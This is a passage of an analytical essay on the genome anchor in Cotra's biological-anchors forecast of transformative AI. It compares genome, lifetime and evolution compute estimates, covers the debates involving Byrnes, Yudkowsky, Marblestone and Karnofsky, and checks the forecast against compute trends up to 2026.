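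| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Ordinary network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Ordinary network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

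The lifetime anchor starts at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI models need much more experience than people do and partly because babies may inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She then ruled out any amount below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar used, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸, but barely affected the genome anchor.

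For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP/s for each, about what a tiny worm's nervous system might perform, to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor instead of Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list 10⁴⁵ as a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, which converts the sunlight that reached Earth into FLOP at the greatest efficiency physics allows. Using the human body's efficiency instead, Ahuja and Schmidt get an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰, close to Cotra's number.

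The genome anchor falls near the middle of the table because two extreme assumptions largely cancel out. Its model has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the medium-horizon network but a horizon more than 5,000 times as long, and Cotra's medians for the two differ by only a factor of ten. This agreement isn't independent evidence for either number, because both use the same F and the same rule for data, and a different choice of H would have moved them further apart.

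The genome anchor also has little influence on Cotra's overall estimate because its weight is only 10%. Cutting the genome to 1% of its size would lower that anchor by two orders of magnitude, but the weighted average of the exponents would fall by only about 0.2, less than a factor of two. Cotra found that using only the three neural-network anchors, with equal weights, gave a similar probability of transformative AI within 30 years.

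## What part of an AI system the genome corresponds to

Cotra's genome anchor treats each byte of DNA as one parameter that training must set. The genome could instead correspond to another part of an AI system, and the choice can change the estimated amount of computation by a factor of millions. Besides its trained weights, a neural network has source code that defines its structure and how it learns. It also has hyperparameters, settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. Training requires starting values for the weights, which are usually random, and a reward or loss function that scores what the network does.

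| The genome is like | A lifetime is like | What developers would have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | One data point | Hundreds of millions of simulated lifetimes |
| Source code and hyperparameters | One training run | A training run, repeated until the settings are right |
| A reward function | One training run with many built-in rewards | A training run, plus the search for good rewards |
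| A compressed starting state for the weights | Further training of a partly prepared network | A shorter training run, plus a search that replaces evolution's |

These comparisons can all be partly right, since different stretches of DNA may play different roles. Each implies that developers would have to repeat a different amount of evolution's work.

### A lifetime as a data point or as a training run

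In an online comment on Cotra's report, Byrnes criticised the genome anchor because an adult brain contains what the person has learned as well as what came from the genome. He could see a reason to use the anchor if people learned nothing during their lives, since everything an adult brain can do would then come from the genome, and training would have to search for that much information.

He instead compared the brain's small number of inherited settings to the small number of hyperparameters in a machine-learning project. He matched the brain's one very long run, about a billion seconds, to the project's one training run, and the huge number of synapses that change during that time to the huge number of weights that change in training.

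| In biology | In Cotra's genome anchor | In Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | One episode within training, such as one play of a game | A whole training run |
| The genome | Parameters that training sets | Hyperparameters that people set |
| An adult's synapses | The model's temporary internal state | The trained parameters |
| Evolution over many lifetimes | One training run | Tuning the settings over several runs |

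Byrnes guessed that developers would need 10 to 100 runs to find good settings, but said he wasn't basing the number on anything in particular. He expected few runs because when each run is expensive, developers try settings on small models, work out what went wrong and extrapolate instead of searching blindly. He believed that OpenAI had trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once.

At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the model, a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds takes 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10 to 100 runs take 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The genome anchor's 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP is roughly one million to ten million times as much, almost entirely because it assumes 750 million episodes instead of at most 100.

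This saving depends on how much computation one run takes. The analogy doesn't determine that, and Cotra's report contains several candidates.

| What one run costs | FLOP per run | FLOP for 10 to 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's own computation, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| A model at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s that learns as fast as a person | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after her upward adjustments | 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ |
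| Cotra's ordinary network with a short horizon | 10³¹ | 10³² to 10³³ |

If each run needs as much data as ordinary training, Byrnes's analogy implies a total close to the genome anchor's. It implies a low total only if developers find a learning algorithm that needs about as little experience as a person does. The number of runs matters less, because tuning can use small models. A hundred trial runs at 1% of full size would only double the total compute.

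One reader of Byrnes's comment added one to two orders of magnitude to the lifetime anchor and kept Cotra's other assumptions. He estimated by eye from her charts that the chance of transformative AI by 2035 was about 50%.

Byrnes also considered an interpretation in which the genome anchor would make more sense if a network's weights held an inherited way of learning and its temporary internal state held what it learned during a lifetime. He objected to this interpretation because networks usually have more weights than temporary state.

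That is less true of recent language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes of temporary data for each token of its input. The temporary data would therefore outgrow the model's 140 gigabytes of weights after about 440,000 tokens. But the lowest estimate of the brain's synaptic storage, 50 terabytes, is over 60,000 times the capacity of the genome, and no language model stores that much temporary data relative to its weights. The 320 kilobytes are also mostly redundant, since 17 bits are enough to identify the token.

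### The dispute over 7.5 megabytes

The same disagreement came up in a 2022 online conversation between Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky estimated the amount of DNA that wires the brain in three steps:

1. The whole genome holds 750 megabytes.
2. If 90% of this is junk, 75 megabytes remain.
3. If 10% of the remainder is for wiring the brain, that leaves 7.5 megabytes.

Step 2 fits the evidence from comparing species, which puts the functional share of the genome at 7% to 13%. Yudkowsky introduced step 3 as a supposition and offered no evidence for it. The result is close to the lower of the two estimates based on the Human Protein Atlas, which are 8 and 51 megabytes.

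Yudkowsky was using the number to argue about morality. Alexander had asked whether an AI punished for stealing would learn not to steal, as most children do, or only not to get caught. Yudkowsky replied that children learn not to steal because evolution has given them the parts from which a conscience can develop. He compared this with an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The weather triggers the coat, but the animal needs more inherited machinery to respond to cold than to grow a thick coat in any weather.

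In Yudkowsky's account, the small genome affected which parts evolution could use, because every innate tendency had to fit into the 7.5 megabytes and arise from single mutations to existing machinery. Our ancestors' brains already predicted other people by imagining being them, so one way to get empathy was to add a small circuit that made them feel some of what they imagined. Training a far larger network by adjusting all its weights at once does not have these limits, and Yudkowsky expected it to produce something quite different.

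The general point about wiring would still hold if the figure were 75 megabytes or 750 kilobytes, because even the whole genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. But we can't tell from the figure whether empathy or any other particular trait was easy for evolution to build, because nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify such a trait.

Alexander then asked why developers couldn't find out how evolution implemented human morality and give an AI the same design. Yudkowsky answered that training a huge network by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, would not produce an evolved human with 7.5 megabytes of wiring information and a childhood. Several readers thought this missed Alexander's suggestion, which was that developers would write the design themselves and use training only for the childhood.

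Byrnes agreed with them. He thought one part of the 7.5 megabytes specifies several learning algorithms, the structure of the networks they train, and hyperparameters that vary with place and time. In his view, the other part calculates rewards and other training signals, and handles jobs such as reflexes and regulating the heart. He considered this much the same sort of material that AI developers keep in their code repositories. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky imagined the 7.5 megabytes as millions of individual weights.

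How developers would build an equivalent of the genome depends on whether it corresponds to weights or to code. At two bytes per weight, 7.5 megabytes hold 3.75 million weights, which developers would have to find by training or by a search like evolution's. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line, 7.5 megabytes hold 300,000 lines of code, which a team of programmers could write if they knew what to put in it.

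Yudkowsky and Byrnes also disagreed about an experiment that psychologists have used as evidence of innate circuits. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule. They do badly with a rule such as "if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is red", but much better with "if you are drinking alcohol, you must be over 18". Yudkowsky gave the usual explanation, that people have built-in cheater detectors. Byrnes thought people did better with the second rule because it was familiar, and predicted they would do as well with a rule about keeping their hands off a hot stove.

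A reader tried both kinds of rule on text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI language model. The model failed the abstract version in all ten attempts and solved the stove version in nine out of ten. The test was small, with one model and a few prompts, but the model showed the same pattern as people even though it has no inherited cheater detector, so the human result doesn't require one either.

### Reward functions and innate circuits

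In Patel's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs the science organisation Convergent Research, argues that much of the brain's inherited information specifies what it should learn. AI developers tend to use simple loss functions, such as one that measures how well a model predicts the next token. Evolution may have produced many complicated loss functions for different parts of the brain at different ages, which together act as a curriculum.

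This idea requires an explanation of how genes can reward something that was absent during evolution. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls this a mystery in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). A desire for food that smells good is easy to build because the nose has sensors that the genes can connect to the reward system, but there is no sensor for being well regarded by other people. Sutskever considered whether evolution might have hard-coded a location in the cortex for such judgements, but rejected the idea because children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

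Marblestone's answer comes from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem of older areas, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, that holds innate responses. Marblestone explains how the two interact using the fear of spiders:

1. An innate circuit detects a small, dark object moving quickly towards the body and makes the person flinch. The flinch also counts as a penalty.
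2. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex just before it happens.
3. The cortex has meanwhile formed a general concept of spiders, so the predictor comes to respond to the word "spider" as well.

The genome then has to specify only the crude detector and how to train a predictor. The rest is learned, and the same method could attach shame to the thought of annoying an expert on a podcast. Patel adds that a reward function may take one line of Python code, so a thousand of them would need little space. At 25 bytes per line, they would take 25 kilobytes, or a third of one per cent of Yudkowsky's figure. Real circuits would surely need more. The detector in step 1 depends on its own visual system, and Marblestone accepts that wiring up such systems would take much of the genome's space.

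Marblestone's evidence comes from cell atlases, especially of the mouse brain, that Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and others have made. These researchers sorted cells into types by which genes are active, and found far more types in the areas he assigns to the Steering Subsystem than in the cortex. He expects this pattern because a learning network can repeat a few cell types and let experience change the synapses. An innate circuit needs more types because it relies on molecular labels to connect particular neurons without learning.

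The atlases don't show how these cells connect or what they do, as Marblestone acknowledges. Many of the unusual types may control breathing, hormones or movement and have nothing to do with reward. The number of types is also a poor measure of information. Thirteen genes, each either on or off, could distinguish 8,192 types, though connecting the cells correctly would take further instructions. When Patel asked how many megabases, or millions of base pairs, the innate circuits need, Marblestone didn't know. The atlases therefore support his claim that innate wiring is concentrated outside the cortex, but not yet the claim that this wiring accounts for most of the part of the genome devoted to the brain.

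The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold about 0.75 gigabytes, not the 3 gigabytes Patel gives in the interview. The correction slightly helps his argument, since he is explaining how so little information can be enough.

If the account is right, forecasters can't derive a definite computing requirement from it. Running a reward function takes very little computation, but testing one may require simulating a whole childhood. Developers could avoid most of the search for a good reward function if neuroscientists worked out the brain's own, which is one reason Marblestone wants to map the whole mouse brain.

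### Evolution and pretraining

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Researchers who compare the genome to trained weights, or to a starting state for them, often compare pretraining to evolution.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in his interview with Patel. He notes that evolution produces zebras that can run within minutes of birth. He says developers can't repeat evolution, but they can give a system some initial knowledge and ability by training it to imitate internet documents. Patel objects that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself.

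Karpathy partly agreed. He accepted that DNA has no room for the brain's weights and must encode learning algorithms in some very compressed form. He then distinguished the facts a model picks up in pretraining from the internal circuits it develops for general skills, such as learning from examples in its input. Only these circuits resemble what evolution provides. Karpathy would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the rest, which he calls the "cognitive core".

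Sutskever doesn't think pretraining has a human counterpart. He sees some similarity to both evolution and childhood, but a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction as much data as a model, knows much less, and understands what they do know more deeply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts pretraining between evolution and human learning in Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). A model starts with random weights, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, so pretraining has to do some of what evolution did. He places a model's learning from its input between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

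This description may be sensible, but it hardly narrows the estimate of the compute required. One lifetime of brain activity comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP and Cotra's evolution anchor to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, so a process between the two could differ from either by many orders of magnitude.

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training is much closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution. The animals in one generation together go through many billions of learning steps, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in the species' genes. Gradient descent changes the weights directly and carries the results forward to the next step, as learning does in a brain. This supports Byrnes's view that a lifetime corresponds to a training run, although Pope was writing about whether AI abilities would suddenly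 jump, not about cost.

### Why people need less data

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by Patel, estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much text as a person gets at 10 trillion tokens, and 500,000 times as much at 100 trillion. A good account of the genome's role should explain how people can learn from so little text when they also inherit little information.

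Other sensory data explains only part of this. Patel estimates that a young adult's total experience, including sight and sound, is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a model's training data. Byrnes notes that vision supplies over 99% of the data entering the brain, yet people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as anyone else. Most of the extra data therefore can't be essential to intelligence.

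The brain's size doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters, by Patel's rough figures. But in the formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022, size and data contribute separately to the model's error:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between N and D to minimize the error, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the total error. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The formula may not hold for models so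 much larger than those the researchers tested, but by its estimate, a factor of thousands remains unexplained.

The genome can't store pretrained knowledge on anything like the scale of Llama 3's weights, though inherited bits may be far more useful than the average bit in a model's weights. Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. At that rate, the 500 million bits of functional DNA could hold what a model stores from seven billion tokens, less than 0.05% of Llama 3's training data.

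A better learning algorithm could close the gap without taking up much space, because it wouldn't have to contain the missing data. Sutskever supports this explanation with an argument from mathematics and programming. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so people may owe those skills to inherited knowledge. But people also learn to write software from little data, even though their ancestors never wrote any, which suggests they have a better general way of learning. Patel adds that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, whereas pretrained models still need large amounts of expert data for new skills.

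Byrnes was replying to an essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent years learning how objects and people move, while a new network starts with no experience. Byrnes agrees, but says nobody can give a general learning algorithm 18 years of varied experience in games, videos and books, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author thinks this is partly because computers are too small. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

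Another participant in that discussion cited a program that learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do. Its designers had written in basic ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals. This is evidence that the right assumptions can replace a lot of data, and that they can be short enough to write by hand. It doesn't show where people get their assumptions, because an adult who plays such a game has been learning about objects since infancy.

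Built-in rewards could also reduce the amount of data a child needs by directing the child's attention. Marblestone mentions eye contact and the wish to learn from knowledgeable people, which would help a child get useful information from adults instead of discovering it alone. This could help even with mathematics, which children mostly learn from others. But rewards only affect what the child tries to learn, so the child still needs an algorithm that can learn it from a few examples.

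Zador thinks the apparent mismatch comes from counting only one lifetime of data. In his view, evolution has extracted regularities from the lives of many quadrillions of animals and stored them in the genome as compressed wiring rules. For example, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and then learn to recognise individuals. He suggests that training artificial networks could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as supervised learning, because it has to replace both evolution and experience.

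When developers adapt a trained network to a new task, they usually copy all or many of its weights, whereas animals can pass on only the more general rules that fit in the genome. This gives Zador a possible answer to Sutskever's point about mathematics. Because language and reasoning appeared so recently, he thinks they may have been relatively easy additions to a brain that evolution had already prepared well, and rules that serve both sight and hearing might also serve mathematics.

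The compression experiments support only part of this. Shuvaev and colleagues' networks had a head start but then learned no faster than ordinary ones. Barabási and colleagues selected wiring rules for quick learning but improved accuracy by only one percentage point, whereas the human advantage that Zador wants to explain is a factor of many thousands.

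## Whether such comparisons can date an invention, and how they have fared

Even if forecasters agreed on what the genome corresponds to, they would still have only a number of FLOP, not a date. To get a date, they have to assume that developers will build AI by a method that needs about that much computation, and then predict when someone will be able to pay for it. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that developers would use a different method. Events since then have mostly tested the predictions about cost.

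### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a dialogue between himself, Moravec, Open Philanthropy and some invented characters. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine reaches a result by a different route from an organism, so it uses resources differently.
2. The amount of a resource that biology used therefore tells us little about how much a machine needs.
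3. That amount falls as people learn more about building such machines.
4. Developers look for the cheapest and quickest method, so a new one can arrive before the old one becomes affordable.

Yudkowsky illustrates step 2 with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks brains and future AIs use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

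Karnofsky, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), replies that he would take an energy anchor seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. This is a fair reply, but it means that the case for counting FLOP depends on experience with AI as well as on facts about the brain.

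Yudkowsky also doubts that the brain is a good standard of efficiency. A neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives in half a second can take at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by running huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel work by doing it one piece at a time, but slow parts working in parallel can't always imitate a long sequence of steps. He concludes that a skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses. His argument implies that estimates based on the brain overstate the computing power needed, but it doesn't show by how much.

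For step 4, he recalls a forecast from around 2006 that AI would need about 10⁴³ operations, to match all the computation in evolution. He dismissed it at the time because the only advantage of repeating evolution was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. Methods that needed less computation had to exist, although hardly anyone could have known that gradient descent would be the one that worked.

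He said changes such as mixture-of-experts models could upset Cotra's calculation. These models divide a network into parts and use only some of them at a time. He didn't expect the technique to have much success, but it has since become common and is used in Kimi K2, for example.

Cotra's forecast allows for better algorithms by lowering the compute requirement at a steady rate. Yudkowsky replies that a steady rate can't represent a new method. By his estimate, it implies that a program built with only 2006 techniques could play professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which he finds absurd.

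A comparison of chess programs shows why the two sides disagree. According to Astral Codex Ten, Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, compared a modern program with Fritz, the world computer champion of 1995. A team with modern software could have won that championship using a fiftieth of the computation, but almost no amount of extra computation would have brought the old software up to the standard of 2015. Progress in algorithms therefore looks modest when measured on tasks the old method could already do, but enormous on tasks it could barely do.

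### Bounds instead of dates

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts much of this. He doubts that anyone will create transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error, as Cotra's calculation supposes. But he thinks that by the time developers can afford that method, they will probably have used either it or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a "soft upper bound", a rough latest date that could slip if developers still lack suitable data or training tasks.

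Using the anchors in this way, he put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He would be mildly surprised if it hadn't arrived by 2060, when Cotra projects that even very large training runs will be affordable.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky points out that Cotra's report contains the same argument. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the probability for the next few years, when obstacles other than compute would matter, and to underestimate it for the 2070s, because someone would probably have found another path by then. She treated the result as a central estimate because she thought these errors might roughly cancel out.

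An upper bound is valid only if the compute-intensive method behind it would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't. He guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, would stop improving at about the level of a future GPT-4. Language models have since become far more capable than GPT-4, so his guess is now a poor reason to reject the bound. Nobody has tested it exactly, though, because developers also changed how they train and run models, for example by having them reason at length before answering.

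The dialogue also includes an objection to Yudkowsky's own position. If Cotra's method would work, her estimate is informative as a soft upper bound. If it wouldn't, Yudkowsky can't say that the estimate is predictably too late, because AI might need even more computation. He admits that there is "some justice" in this and separates his two claims. He says the anchors are very weak evidence about when AI will arrive, and that his own view of the field independently suggests Cotra's dates are too late. He still doesn't accept the bound, but because the two claims are separate, an early arrival of AI wouldn't prove him right about the anchors.

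He also mentions Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put AI 30 years away, as Cotra did. Matthew Barnett checked the law against a collection of past forecasts, and a line fitted to all of them didn't match it well. After he removed forecasts of dates beyond 2100, the median forecast put AI 25 years away. Karnofsky answers that "a few decades" may have been a reasonable forecast for the last few decades. In 1988, Moravec forecast AI for 2010, which would look quite good if AI arrived between 2025 and 2040.

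Alexander parodied the whole method in a 2022 post. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, measures it, and predicts that people will build spaceships once ships are as big as the Moon. Ships are doubling in length every 18 years, so the scientist forecasts 2052, the same year as Cotra. Ship length is easy to measure but has nothing to do with space travel. Computation is a better basis for a forecast, because adding more of it has repeatedly improved AI.

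All these objections apply to every anchor, but the genome anchor has further problems. Genome size doesn't track an animal's intelligence, much of the genome concerns parts of the body other than the brain, and developers don't train networks that resemble a genome. Alexander adds that a genome-like program has to grow into a brain before anyone can test it, which takes time that evolution had but developers may not.

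These problems matter little to Cotra's overall date, because the genome anchor has only 10% of the weight. Alexander tried his own settings in her spreadsheet, removing the genome anchor, giving more weight to the lifetime anchor and changing the rates for spending, prices and algorithms. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

### How a number of FLOP becomes a year

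In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, the genome anchor's median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP would have cost 3 × 10¹⁶ dollars, far more than the world produces in a year. Cotra's model brings the cost within reach through three trends, which Epoch AI summarises:

- **Spending:** The budget for the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.
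- **Hardware prices:** The cost of a FLOP halves every two and a half years.
- **Algorithms:** The number of FLOP needed halves every two to three years. For the genome anchor, Cotra chose three years and assumed that the total reduction would never exceed a factor of 1,000.

The table applies these rates to the genome anchor.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP that the budget buys | FLOP needed |
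|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10³¹ |
| 2042 | $360 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 1.9 × 10³¹ |

The values in the last two columns become equal during 2042. The budget would then be close to 1% of American GDP, assuming growth of 3% a year, so a slightly lower limit on spending would delay the date.

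A quicker method uses a single growth rate for effective compute, which is the physical amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the genome anchor was ten orders of magnitude higher. Effective compute would reach the anchor by 2038 if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, or by 2030 if it grew by a factor of 10.7.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander gives 3.6 as the yearly growth factor that Cotra expected and 10.7 as the factor in Epoch AI's data. The measured figure is the product of 3.6 times more physical compute and 3.0 times better algorithms each year. The forecast figure may be a slip, because it matches the physical compute part of the measured figure and because Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4. If so, Alexander's comparison makes her error look smaller than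 it was.

### Why Cotra's date was too late

In Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and the chance of it arriving by 2031 was 10%. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Alexander reports that by early 2026, most people who expected current methods to succeed gave dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

He blames the error mainly on the model's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. She relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She then chose a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a simple benchmark.

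Researchers later found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet's performance had become easy, like beating the chess champion of 1995, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute, by contrast, has been accurate so far. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The agreement is partly luck. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, less than the billion Cotra expected, so developers got more computation per dollar than she assumed. She also left out the length of training runs, and Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

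Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters for the genome anchor.

| Change to Cotra's assumptions | Year the genome anchor becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, up to her limit of 1,000-fold | 2039 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, with no limit | 2031 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6 times a year from Grok 4's level | 2034 |
| Both measured rates, with no limit on algorithms | 2029 |

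The last date is slightly earlier than the quick calculation gave because Grok 4 was ahead of that trend. Alexander is right that algorithms make the largest difference, but only if one drops both Cotra's rate and her limit. If their efficiency tripled every year, algorithms would have become 1,000 times more efficient by late 2026. Nobody knows how much further they can improve, so extending the measured rate to 2030 requires a new assumption.

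In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of about 2030. Crox changed both the growth rates and the estimate of the compute needed for full automation, but Alexander, who uses the 2030 date as evidence, presents it as the result of correcting the growth rates. The new growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and inferred from this that full automation would take 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The two changes together moved the central date to 2028, and the average over several scenarios was 2030.

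About half of the improvement therefore came from cutting the compute requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude. The new requirement is based on a judgement about what existing AI can do, not on a biological quantity, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the anchors were sound and only the growth rates were wrong.

### Whether a correct date would vindicate the anchors

Alexander also tests the corrected model by noting that it agrees with what informed people now expect. This compares one forecast with another, since transformative AI hasn't arrived. Even if it did arrive in 2030, it would be hard to tell which anchor was right. The table starts from GPT-3 in 2020 and gives the year effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians.

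| Anchor | Median FLOP | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2037 |

The median estimates of the compute required differ by a factor of ten trillion, but if compute grows at the faster rate, tenfold a year, the dates they imply span 13 years. A tenfold error in an anchor therefore moves the date by one year. AI arriving in 2030 would be consistent with the genome anchor, the medium-horizon anchor, or all the anchors being wrong. It would show only that compute had grown fast and that the amount AI needed was within a very wide range.

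Alexander similarly says that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He can't tell whether this means the method worked or Cotra was lucky. It would be better to test the parts of an anchor separately. If the first transformative model turned out to have about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, or to need that many data points each lasting years, a surprising prediction from the genome anchor would have been right, but nothing about the models of 2026 suggests either.

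The model also understated uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used single values for how fast computing prices fell and algorithms improved. She put wide ranges on the anchors, but the uncertainty about these rates turned out to matter most.

### The anchors and the training runs of 2026

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave that rate in November 2026. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so the largest training run with a published estimate is still that of Grok 4, from July 2025. If the trend continued, the largest run of late 2026 would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

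Performing 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have been feasible. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected the largest site to be able to do more than 40 such runs a month by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take that site about six months.

Cotra stated her requirements for 2020 algorithms, so the fair comparison is with effective compute, which adjusts for later improvements in algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to one of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020, and a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 would be equivalent to one of 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

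| Anchor | Raw compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 (10²⁴) | Passed in 2022 | Passed |
| Lifetime anchor after Cotra's adjustments (10²⁸) | Not known to be reached; Grok 4 used a twentieth | Passed |
| Neural network, short horizon (10³¹) | Far off | Nearly reached, if the trend held |
| Genome (3 × 10³³) | Six million times Grok 4 | About 500 times more than the late-2026 estimate |
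| Neural network, medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | Far off | About 5,000 times more |
| Neural network, long horizon (10³⁸) | Far off | About 17 million times more |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | Far off | About 17 billion times more |

The first row refers to Google's PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Some variants of the genome anchor have also been passed. With a horizon of one hour instead of 5.5 years, the anchor requires 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Grok 4 exceeded in effective FLOP. If only 1% of the genome is counted and the horizon stays at 5.5 years, the requirement is 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, about twice the estimate for late 2026.

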